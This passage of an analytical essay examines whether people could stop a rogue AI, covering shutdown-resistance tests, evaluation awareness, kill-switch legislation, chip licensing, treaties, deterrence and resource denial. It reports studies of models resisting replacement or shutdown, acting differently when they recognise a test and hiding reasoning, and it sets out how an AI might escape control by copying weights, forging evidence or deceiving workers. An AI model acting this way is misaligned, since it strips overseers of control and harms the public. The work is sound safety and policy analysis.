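Thorstad's point about harm still stands. None of these experiments gave a model the power to cause a catastrophe, and one that won't abandon a half-finished repair might stop at once on learning that people would die. The tests can't show whether it would. Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in the prompt, and that a model with a bad goal from its training might resist more. They also measured only what happened after an order arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operators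 never to give one would get a perfect score.

### When a model recognises the test

The results also depend on models behaving in tests as they would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a model may appear more cooperative in tests, especially if it infers that its developer will release it only if it seems safe. A paperclip maximiser planning a treacherous turn would pretend to cooperate in tests so that it would be released.

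AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Sonnet 5 model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page says that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of such awareness Apollo had seen. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, and says the assessment was withheld because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

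This recognition can accompany much better behaviour. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 did something seriously harmful to prevent this in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. Because the model's own judgement determined the grouping, the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

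Recognising that a scenario is artificial can also make a model behave worse. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* found that Gemini behaved better than usual when its reasoning identified a scenario as a safety test or a trap, and worse when it identified one as a puzzle or fiction. Test results may therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it. In Zhang's experiment, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

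To measure how recognisable their tests were, Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 95% or higher for both benchmarks, but 79% for the sessions with real developers. Genuine transcripts from ordinary use scored 81%, so the developer sessions looked no more like tests than real work did. The failure rate in the developer sessions was 1.4%, between the rates on the two benchmarks, so making the tests less obvious did not reveal much hidden resistance. The model under test might still have detected something that the two judges missed. The same sessions averaged only 43% without the stop order, so the order itself was a strong clue.

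Researchers often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations, picked up in training, may make models behave more safely even when they never mention a test. Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

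## Who would order a shutdown, and would they do it in time?

A model that always obeys an order to stop is no safer if nobody gives the order. Somebody has to notice the problem, decide that it justifies a shutdown, have the authority to order one, and take the blame if it was a false alarm. All of this takes time, which the AI could use to copy itself somewhere else.

### When a shutdown is worth the cost

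A simple rule compares the cost of stopping with the loss that stopping would prevent. Let p be the probability of a disaster if the AI keeps running, L the loss in that disaster, and C the cost of a shutdown. Leaving the AI on has an expected loss of p × L, so shutting it down is better when:

p > C ÷ L

If a shutdown would cost $1 billion and a disaster $1 trillion, the shutdown is worth its cost once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.1%. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss from a disaster is $10 billion, ten times the cost of the shutdown.

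This assumes that a shutdown would certainly prevent the disaster. If it had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold would double to 0.2%. The rule would also produce many false alarms. Operators who shut an AI down each time the risk reached exactly 0.1% would do so needlessly 999 times in 1,000, even though each decision was sound. Most managers who followed the rule would lose their jobs before a shutdown proved necessary.

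### Who pays for the disaster

A company counts its own losses when deciding whether to shut down an AI. Suppose it would pay the whole $1 billion cost of a shutdown but bear only 1% of the damage from a disaster, or $10 billion. A shutdown would then be worthwhile for the company only if the risk of disaster were above 10%. For society as a whole, the threshold would be 0.1%. At any risk between the two, the company does better by leaving on an AI that society would want it to turn off.

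A company could plausibly bear as little as 1% of the damage it causes, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If a $10 billion company causes $1 trillion of damage, it goes bankrupt and other people bear the remaining $990 billion. Vermeer has remarked that incentives work against using a switch, and this is one reason. Another is that the company loses revenue as soon as it stops the AI, while nobody can show that the shutdown prevented any harm.

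Human extinction is a partial exception, because it would kill the company's executives too. If they believe the danger is real, they should want a low threshold for shutting down their AI. But they may also think a competitor is about to release something just as dangerous. Shutting down their own AI would then lose them customers and do very little to reduce the risk of extinction.

Governments have better incentives than the company. If one country would suffer a quarter of the damage, its government should order a shutdown when the chance of disaster reaches 0.4%, which is much closer to the ideal threshold than the company's 10%. The official who signs the order may still hesitate, since voters will notice the outage without seeing that it prevented a disaster.

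### Waiting for better evidence

People who are unsure will usually want to investigate first. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI is dangerous, and one more day of investigation would settle the matter. Shutting it down now costs $1 billion for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the AI turns out to be harmless, but a dangerous one might escape during the day. If h is the chance that a dangerous AI escapes, the expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is:

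0.01 × [1,000h + (1 − h)]

This is less than $1 billion as long as h is below about 9.9%. Waiting a day can therefore make sense if the switch is very likely to work tomorrow. For the company that bears only 1% of the damage, the 1,000 becomes 10. Its cost of waiting never exceeds $100 million, so it would do better to wait even if it knew that a dangerous AI would be beyond the reach of the switch by morning.

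The delay gains nothing, however, if the AI is a maximiser that hides its intentions well enough to look the same the next day.

### Who could give the order today

The developer, or the company running the AI, can usually stop it without asking anyone. A government can also get a cooperative company to act quickly, as the US government did with Anthropic in June 2026. The law matters most when the company refuses or has lost control.

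Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that no US federal or state official could cut the electricity to a rogue AI both quickly and lawfully. If private firms would not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts.

They give an example in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. Several parties might stop it, but each has a problem:

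- The firm sees nothing wrong, because the agent is giving it false records.
- The model's original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.
- The data centre's operator may be unwilling to act or hard to reach, and a court order takes time.
- The electricity company can cut the supply, but backup power may keep the building running.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous AI because officials facing the end of civilisation might ignore the legal obstacles. That is a fair assumption if everyone can see the emergency, but a paperclip maximiser would try to hide the emergency.

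They identify four reasons why people might never get as far as cutting an AI's power. The developer might be unwilling or unable to stop the AI, the AI might have turned the developer's own systems against it, or people might not agree in time that the situation was serious enough. If these failures were independent and each had a 10% chance, all four would coincide in one emergency in 10,000. But a capable AI could cause them all together by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people involved.

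### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Under the bill's text, any of these would count if it happened outside structured testing:

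- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could then order the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off users or shut the AI down, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would verify. Even without an order, companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

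This is better than waiting for people to die, because hiding something from its monitors is enough to justify an order against an AI. But somebody has to discover what it hid, and the Secretary can act only after an incident has happened. If experts gave a 1% chance that a well-behaved model was a paperclip maximiser, the Secretary could not use this power, even though that is ten times the threshold in the earlier example.

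The exception for testing could also cause trouble. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations. Lawmakers cited that breach in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Yet a company's lawyers could argue that the bill didn't cover a similar breach because it was part of a structured test. The government could reply that a test is no longer controlled once the AI has left it. A clearer bill would explicitly cover escapes from tests.

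The bill covers only companies that offer the AI to others and made at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The AI must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The mid-sized firm in Colgan's example might be too small to be covered. Its supplier might be large enough, but couldn't stop the agent. A model that its developer used only internally might also fall outside these definitions, though the Secretary would have to update them every year.

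A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company that only just qualified would make about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so it could hardly ignore a fine nearly 15 times as large. One making $100 million a day could pay the fine and keep four-fifths of its revenue. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would put more pressure on a rich company but take longer.

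### Other proposals

Several other proposals would give officials emergency powers. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to leading developers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 among the kill-switch proposals. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Republican Senator John Kennedy tried in September 2026 to advance an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. Rand Paul objected. The UK government rejected a kill-switch proposal the same month.

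California has moved further, though it has no such law yet. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked experts to consider whether the state should require companies to build a kill switch, an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Two months later, the experts recommended that companies develop independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

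| Proposal | Who could give the order | When | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Before the House |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Before the House |
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | Awaiting legislation |

The FRONTIER Act and California's plan would let officials act before the harm occurred, as a paperclip maximiser would require, but they are vague. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes this criticism of California's plan and of the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal outlined on 19 November that would let officials stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". Neither plan's wording specifies what evidence would be enough. Lawmakers can reduce this vagueness by listing warning signs that justify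 an order, but a list long enough to catch a careful maximiser would also catch many harmless systems.

### Abuse and accidents

Paul's reasons for blocking Kennedy's bill included its risks and the need to understand AI regulation better first, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an opinion piece that took Paul's side. Businesses have a more immediate worry that if an official shuts down a model by mistake, every company that relies on it may have to stop work too.

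The power could also be abused. An official who could turn off a company's main product would have influence over that company even without doing so. The AI Kill Switch Act makes abuse easier because its last category is so broad that, read literally, it could include a coding agent that cheats on an assignment. With enough agents at work, some would do things like that every day, so a Secretary who wanted grounds for an order could usually find them quickly.

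The bill does contain protections. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, and Congress must receive a report. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. But the order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders, which can take five days, and if the Secretary doesn't reply, the request fails.

It would be hard to strengthen the appeal much without making the switch useless. If an appeal suspended the order, a maximiser or its owner could use one to gain several days in which the maximiser could escape. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. A better compromise would be for them to take effect at once but expire after a few days unless a judge renewed them, which would limit the damage from a mistaken or corrupt order without delaying a justified one.

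Whoever held the switch would also have to protect it from attackers. A criminal who could forge an order might shut down thousands of businesses without breaking into any of them. Requiring two officials to approve each order would make forgery harder but would add some delay.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran an exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, to find out what a government would need in a crisis of this kind. Players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

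The four groups had 11 to 14 players each, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones.

The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

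All four groups got stuck on who was behind the attack. If it was China, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter further aggression, for example against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread. It would have been hard to do both, so a maximiser that left false evidence pointing to China could turn the countries best placed to stop it against each other.

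Players did find some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might have been compromised. But they doubted that the government could carry out a wider shutdown, and didn't know which machines were most at risk or which infrastructure to disconnect first. Lacking a better guide, they started with the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted to know how much their emergency measures would harm the public, but nobody could tell them.

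In two of the exercises, players disagreed about what the government should ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. In two exercises, players also raised concerns about security and civil rights if the government required shutdown switches in many products.

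Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half of the exercise. The scenario made this conclusion likely because the AI had already spread before anyone identified it, so the exercise is little guide to how officials would handle an early warning from a single data centre. Four two-hour discussions also cannot predict what a real government would do. But the experienced players, told to act quickly, lacked basic information that somebody could have collected beforehand. They asked for a response plan, backup systems, secure communications and an established channel to China.

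### Deciding in advance

In a 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues found similar gaps in actual emergency preparedness. Governments and developers had no agreed list of the best warning signs that people were losing control of an AI. Detection depended mainly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Companies' safety policies had no consistent way of escalating a problem and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

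They recommended that governments agree on a definition and criteria for detection, and consider making companies report incidents. Developers should set out who takes over as a problem gets worse, and practise the procedure regularly. Governments should also protect employees who report dangers, because an engineer may notice a problem long before an executive who would lose money by stopping is willing to hear about it.

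Agreeing on a shutdown threshold beforehand also improves incentives. A manager can more easily defend stopping an AI because the rules required it than stopping it on a hunch. And it is easier for the company to choose a sensible rule before it knows how much money a particular shutdown would cost.

Stopping an AI in stages makes early action cheaper. Suppose pausing one suspicious agent for an hour costs $1,000. If the pause could prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it is worthwhile when the chance that it will do so is above one in a billion. Even a company that would bear only 1% of the loss should pause the agent if that chance is above one in ten million. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider similar measures, from slowing a model down to switching it off, when there is evidence of a credible risk.

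Some companies have adopted time limits, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity. How well the rule works will depend on whether the company's monitors notice the activity and whether staff follow the rule when pausing is expensive, but 30 minutes is the right sort of timescale. At the earlier example's rate of ten gigabytes a day, an AI could smuggle out about 0.2 gigabytes of its weights in that time, compared with 150 gigabytes in the 15 days that the bill allows for reporting an incident.

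## Could people deny it chips, power, money and labour?

A shutdown order can't stop a copy of an AI that nobody can find, but that copy still needs working chips and electricity. Resource denial means stopping an AI by withholding the resources it needs or using them up first. Some proposed software, for example, would use up a rogue AI's processing power (compute). To make paperclips, a maximiser would need compute, electricity, money for whatever it couldn't steal, and workers or robots to dig up iron, mend power lines and build factories. People control nearly all of these things today.

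Cutting off an AI's electricity would take effect much faster than cutting off its supply of new chips. A computer without power stops at once, or when its batteries and generators run out. But if 10% of an AI's chips failed each year and it could get no replacements, it would still have about 35% of them (0.9¹⁰) after ten years. Cutting off new chips could stop a small AI from growing, but it would do little to one that already had enough.

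### Chips that need a licence

Chips are the easiest of these inputs to control, because very few companies can make the best ones. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a few allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. Apart from the United States, it names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as especially important. If those countries agreed, every new leading chip could come with a built-in control.

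CNAS proposed an operating licence, which would work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a security module into each data-centre chip.
2. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence for that particular chip, valid for a limited time.
3. The module checks that the licence is genuine and current, and that the chip's basic software is approved and up to date.
4. If any check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

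Requiring chips to have a renewable licence to keep running has an advantage over an ordinary shutdown command, which has to reach the machine and which a capable AI might intercept. Officials could stop a licensed chip by not renewing its licence, and an AI that cut the chip off from the outside world would only block the renewal the chip needs.

The longer a licence lasts, the longer a chip can keep running after officials stop renewing it. If licences lasted 30 days and their renewal dates were evenly spread, chips would run for another 15 days on average. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip should need a message every minute to keep running. That would stop a rogue AI almost immediately, but a two-minute fault in the signal would also stop every hospital and business that relied on those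 chips.

Much of the technology already exists. Apple uses controls on its chips to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps in 18 months to four years.

The hardest part of that work is defending a chip against someone who can take it apart. CNAS acknowledged that commercial versions aren't usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against such attackers, possibly including governments, among problems that still need research. Engineers have proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them. A draft US law, the Chip Security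 Act, would have chips report their location, but CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft doesn't specify what happens if users fake the signal.

CNAS proposes starting with chips that would permanently show any tampering, and sending inspectors to check them. This should deter a company that would lose its business if caught, but it is less likely to deter a maximiser, which would need the chips only until it was strong enough to ignore the inspectors.

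A maximiser might also attack whoever issues the licences instead of the chips themselves. If it stole the secret key used to sign licences, it could license its own chips and refuse licences to everyone else. Requiring several countries to sign each licence would make that theft harder. But a maximiser that nobody yet suspected wouldn't need to steal the key, because its licences would be renewed along with everyone else's.

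Licences also wouldn't cover chips that people already own. CNAS wanted them mainly for data-centre chips, but in 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models (Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*). A licensing scheme would therefore be much less useful against a small copy running on old chips than against an AI that needed thousands of the newest ones.

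### A treaty to limit training

Governments could instead try to stop anyone from training a dangerous AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for this purpose at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition and press other countries to join. Because training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, the treaty would limit the total:

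- Below 10²² steps, developers could train a model without asking anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ steps, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ steps, training would be illegal.

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many steps. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI.

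To enforce the limits, the coalition would track down existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory, and send inspectors wherever people used them in large numbers. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Sixteen hidden chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful steps a second, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in about two years. A hundred such groups working together perfectly could reach the upper limit in a week, although slow connections between them would cause delays. Hiding 1,600 chips may not be very difficult. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, which is equivalent to about 96,000 H100s at the 2025 price.

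The treaty would also ban research aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but cite an estimate that the number of computing steps needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a single chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to worry about home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of steps by a factor of about 7.2. Scher and colleagues think a ban would be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

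An obvious objection to the treaty is that the United States and China won't sign it. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025, but argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that they could start with smaller measures. Hall reports that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in September 2026, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the idea. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and the treaty could last for decades. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues expect that a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

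Tracking AI chips and researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This reply is more persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, because the surveillance would begin immediately.

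The treaty would also have to take effect before a maximiser is trained, because a limit on training does nothing to one that already exists. Scher and colleagues say that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of improving AI, governments would also need to control how people run models, which would be more invasive. Models are getting closer to meeting the second condition. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

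### Threatening a rival's data centres

A government that refuses to sign a treaty might still be deterred by a threat to its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country tried to build a superintelligence that could dominate other countries or escape control, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this in advance would deter every country from trying.

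Under MAIM, rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage. If the project continued, they could delete its code or launch cyberattacks on its data centres and power plants, then attack the buildings physically. The most extreme steps would be a large attack on many data centres or a threat to something unrelated to AI. MAIM would, in effect, let other countries shut down machines whose owners refused to do so. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) mentions a similar idea in a 2023 article by Yudkowsky, who wanted the members of an AI treaty to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

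Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that such threats are realistic because leading AI projects are easy targets. Their data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr disagrees, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each would have to decide when to strike based on unreliable intelligence, with no obvious threshold for acting, and a mistake could start a war. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, which would make the right moment to strike even harder to identify.

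Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is one fairly clear line, and that rivals should act when a large fleet of AIs begins designing the next generation without human help. Most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, so rivals would have time to respond. They add that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

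Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a country loses its AI project whether it gives up or its rivals destroy it, so it might as well continue. But a country that gives up keeps the buildings and could use them for something else. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

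The threat is much less useful against a maximiser that hides its intentions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. A maximiser that had fooled its own engineers would probably fool foreign spies too. It might even exploit MAIM by forging evidence that a rival AI project had crossed the line, so that a foreign government would destroy that project.

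Both sides of the argument expect MAIM to be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it would not last because better hardware and algorithms would let a country build a dangerous AI with less equipment and fewer visible targets. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would last for some years while countries moved towards inspections and agreements. This is probably the best argument for MAIM, because fear of sabotage might persuade a government to admit inspectors when concern about paperclip maximisers would not.

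### Electricity and money

Electricity companies and data-centre operators control the power supply, and a large AI can't easily hide from them. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity as a big city, and Scher and colleagues list power use among the clues that could lead inspectors to hidden chips. Finding a small AI this way would be much harder, because sixteen H100s at full power use only about 11 kilowatts, as much as a powerful electric shower.

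Money also limits a large operation much more than a small one. The one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An AI acting secretly would struggle to spend that much without a bank or chip supplier asking who the customer was. But with $10 million it could buy about 320 H100s at the 2025 price, and many ordinary businesses spend that much on equipment.

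A maximiser that hadn't revealed its goal wouldn't need to raise money secretly. Its developers would pay for its chips and electricity as long as they thought it was a valuable product, and they would spend more as it did its work better.

If a paperclip maximiser escaped, the authorities could freeze its accounts and cancel its cloud contracts, if they could identify them. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could get more money by trading on financial markets, deceiving people or hacking financial institutions. It couldn't count on easy trading profits, because it would be competing with firms that have their own AI, but it would need only one of these methods to work.

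It might also steal compute rather than buy it. Stewart mentions an upper estimate from Epoch AI that the world could soon have enough compute for nearly two billion AI agents if they use cheap models. An AI that seized a thousandth of that compute could run up to two million agents.

### How falling costs weaken a limit

A budget that is much too small today may be enough in a few years. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. In one case, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for about one 725th of the cost.

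Suppose that running an AI with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion, and that a rogue AI has only $1 million. Its budget is 1,000 times too small. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the budget will be enough after t years, where:

rᵗ = 1,000, so t = log 1,000 ÷ log r

At 13-fold a year, that takes about 2.7 years. The answer depends heavily on which measure of cost one uses:

| Measure | Yearly fall | Time until the budget is enough |
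|---|---|---|
| Cost of a benchmark score, just after a model first reaches it | 75-fold | 1.6 years |
| Cost of a benchmark score, on average | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| Cost of a benchmark score, two years after a model first reaches it | 4.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| Arithmetic steps needed to train a model of given ability | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Market price of AI services, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 9.5 years |

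The first three rows use figures from Roodman and Bye, who found that the cost of reaching any given score falls fastest at first, possibly because companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. This slowdown may give people less extra time than it seems to. If the rate fell steadily, on a logarithmic scale, from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold a year over two years and then stayed there, the cost would still fall a thousandfold in about 2.7 years.

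The last row comes from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a price index built from 21,024 posted prices. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write out much more reasoning for each one. Earlier estimates of how fast prices fall, collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the method.

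Roodman and Bye's measure is probably more relevant here, since a rogue AI short of money would look for the cheapest way to do a fixed job, whatever other customers were paying. But benchmark questions are short and have known answers, whereas taking over a factory would involve long, unpredictable work with many failed attempts, and its cost may fall more slowly. Prices can also fall because companies are selling at a loss, which wouldn't help an AI that had to run its own chips.

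The starting point for the calculation is also unclear. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody knows what one would cost to run, or whether a rogue AI's budget would be 1,000 times too small or a million times too small. At 13-fold a year, a budget a million times too small would be enough after about 5.4 years, if the trend lasted that long.

Denying compute could slow the fall in costs, much of which comes from large companies using huge amounts of compute to discover better methods. If a treaty limited training and research so that costs only halved each year, a thousandfold fall would take ten years instead of 2.7. This is a good argument for restricting research as well as chips. But the maximiser could do research too, and it wouldn't obey the treaty.

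### Does it need people?

For now, an AI needs people to keep its machines running. Vermeer told Hall that the most obvious limit on an AI is that it has to get many things done in the physical world. Miners dig up the metal for its chips, technicians replace chips that fail, and repair crews fix power lines after storms.

Some critics of AI risk find this dependence reassuring. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in a 2023 article that a superintelligence would recognise it and try to preserve humanity, since people would be "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". They say a superintelligence would need people until the whole economy was automated, which is a long way off, and that people would pass many milestones before then at which they could change their minds. Swoboda and colleagues, who discuss the article, call this the "checkpoints for intervention"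 argument.

A maximiser's need for human labour is a good argument against one kind of disaster. If it killed everyone while it still needed technicians, its machines would soon stop working and it would make few paperclips, so it would have a strong reason to wait. But it could depend on people without obeying them, as a farmer depends on cows but still runs the farm.

The AI's dependence on human workers would give people control only if they refused to work for it, and they couldn't refuse without knowing they were working for it. A technician at a power station would not know which of its customers was a maximiser. The maximiser could hire staff through an ordinary company, pay them well and give each of them a harmless task. If someone turned down the money, it could forge an instruction from their manager or threaten them. It would also need only a small part of humanity. If ten million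 workers were enough, 99.9% of people could refuse and it would still have most of the staff it needed.

Swoboda and colleagues go further and argue that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help, because it would be skilled at manipulating markets and public opinion and at breaking into computers, including those that control weapons. These skills would help it gain control of a copper mine, but it would still need miners until robots could do their work. Large projects are also difficult to hide. A chip plant takes years to build and depends on specialised suppliers in several countries, so governments that knew what to look for could stop one.

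The critics' case is therefore stronger than Swoboda and colleagues allow, but only if people discover the danger while the AI still needs them. Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. But they doubt that people would follow the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one", because that would mean recognising a dangerous AI before finishing it and persuading every competitor to stop. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading laboratory joined.

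### What robots can do now

Robots have begun to do some of this work. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot using its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof-of-concept trial. General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

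A 96% success rate is less impressive for a long job. If a repair took 50 steps and the robot had an independent 96% chance of getting each step right, it would finish without a mistake only about 13% of the time. Robots can often correct a mistake and carry on, but picking up a dropped car part is much easier than repairing a damaged power station transformer.

Driverless cars have been used more widely outside factories. Waymo's give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and by the company's own analysis they have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would. But in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. A machine can outperform people at a routine job and still need them when something unusual happens, as it often does in running an electricity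 grid.

To be self-sufficient, an AI would need robots that could do every essential job, including making and repairing robots. If they could do 99% of the work in an industry with 100,000 employees, the AI would still need about 1,000 people. Those people could stop the industry by walking out, but the AI could bribe, deceive or threaten 1,000 people far more easily than 100,000. Human control might therefore be very weak well before the last job was automated.

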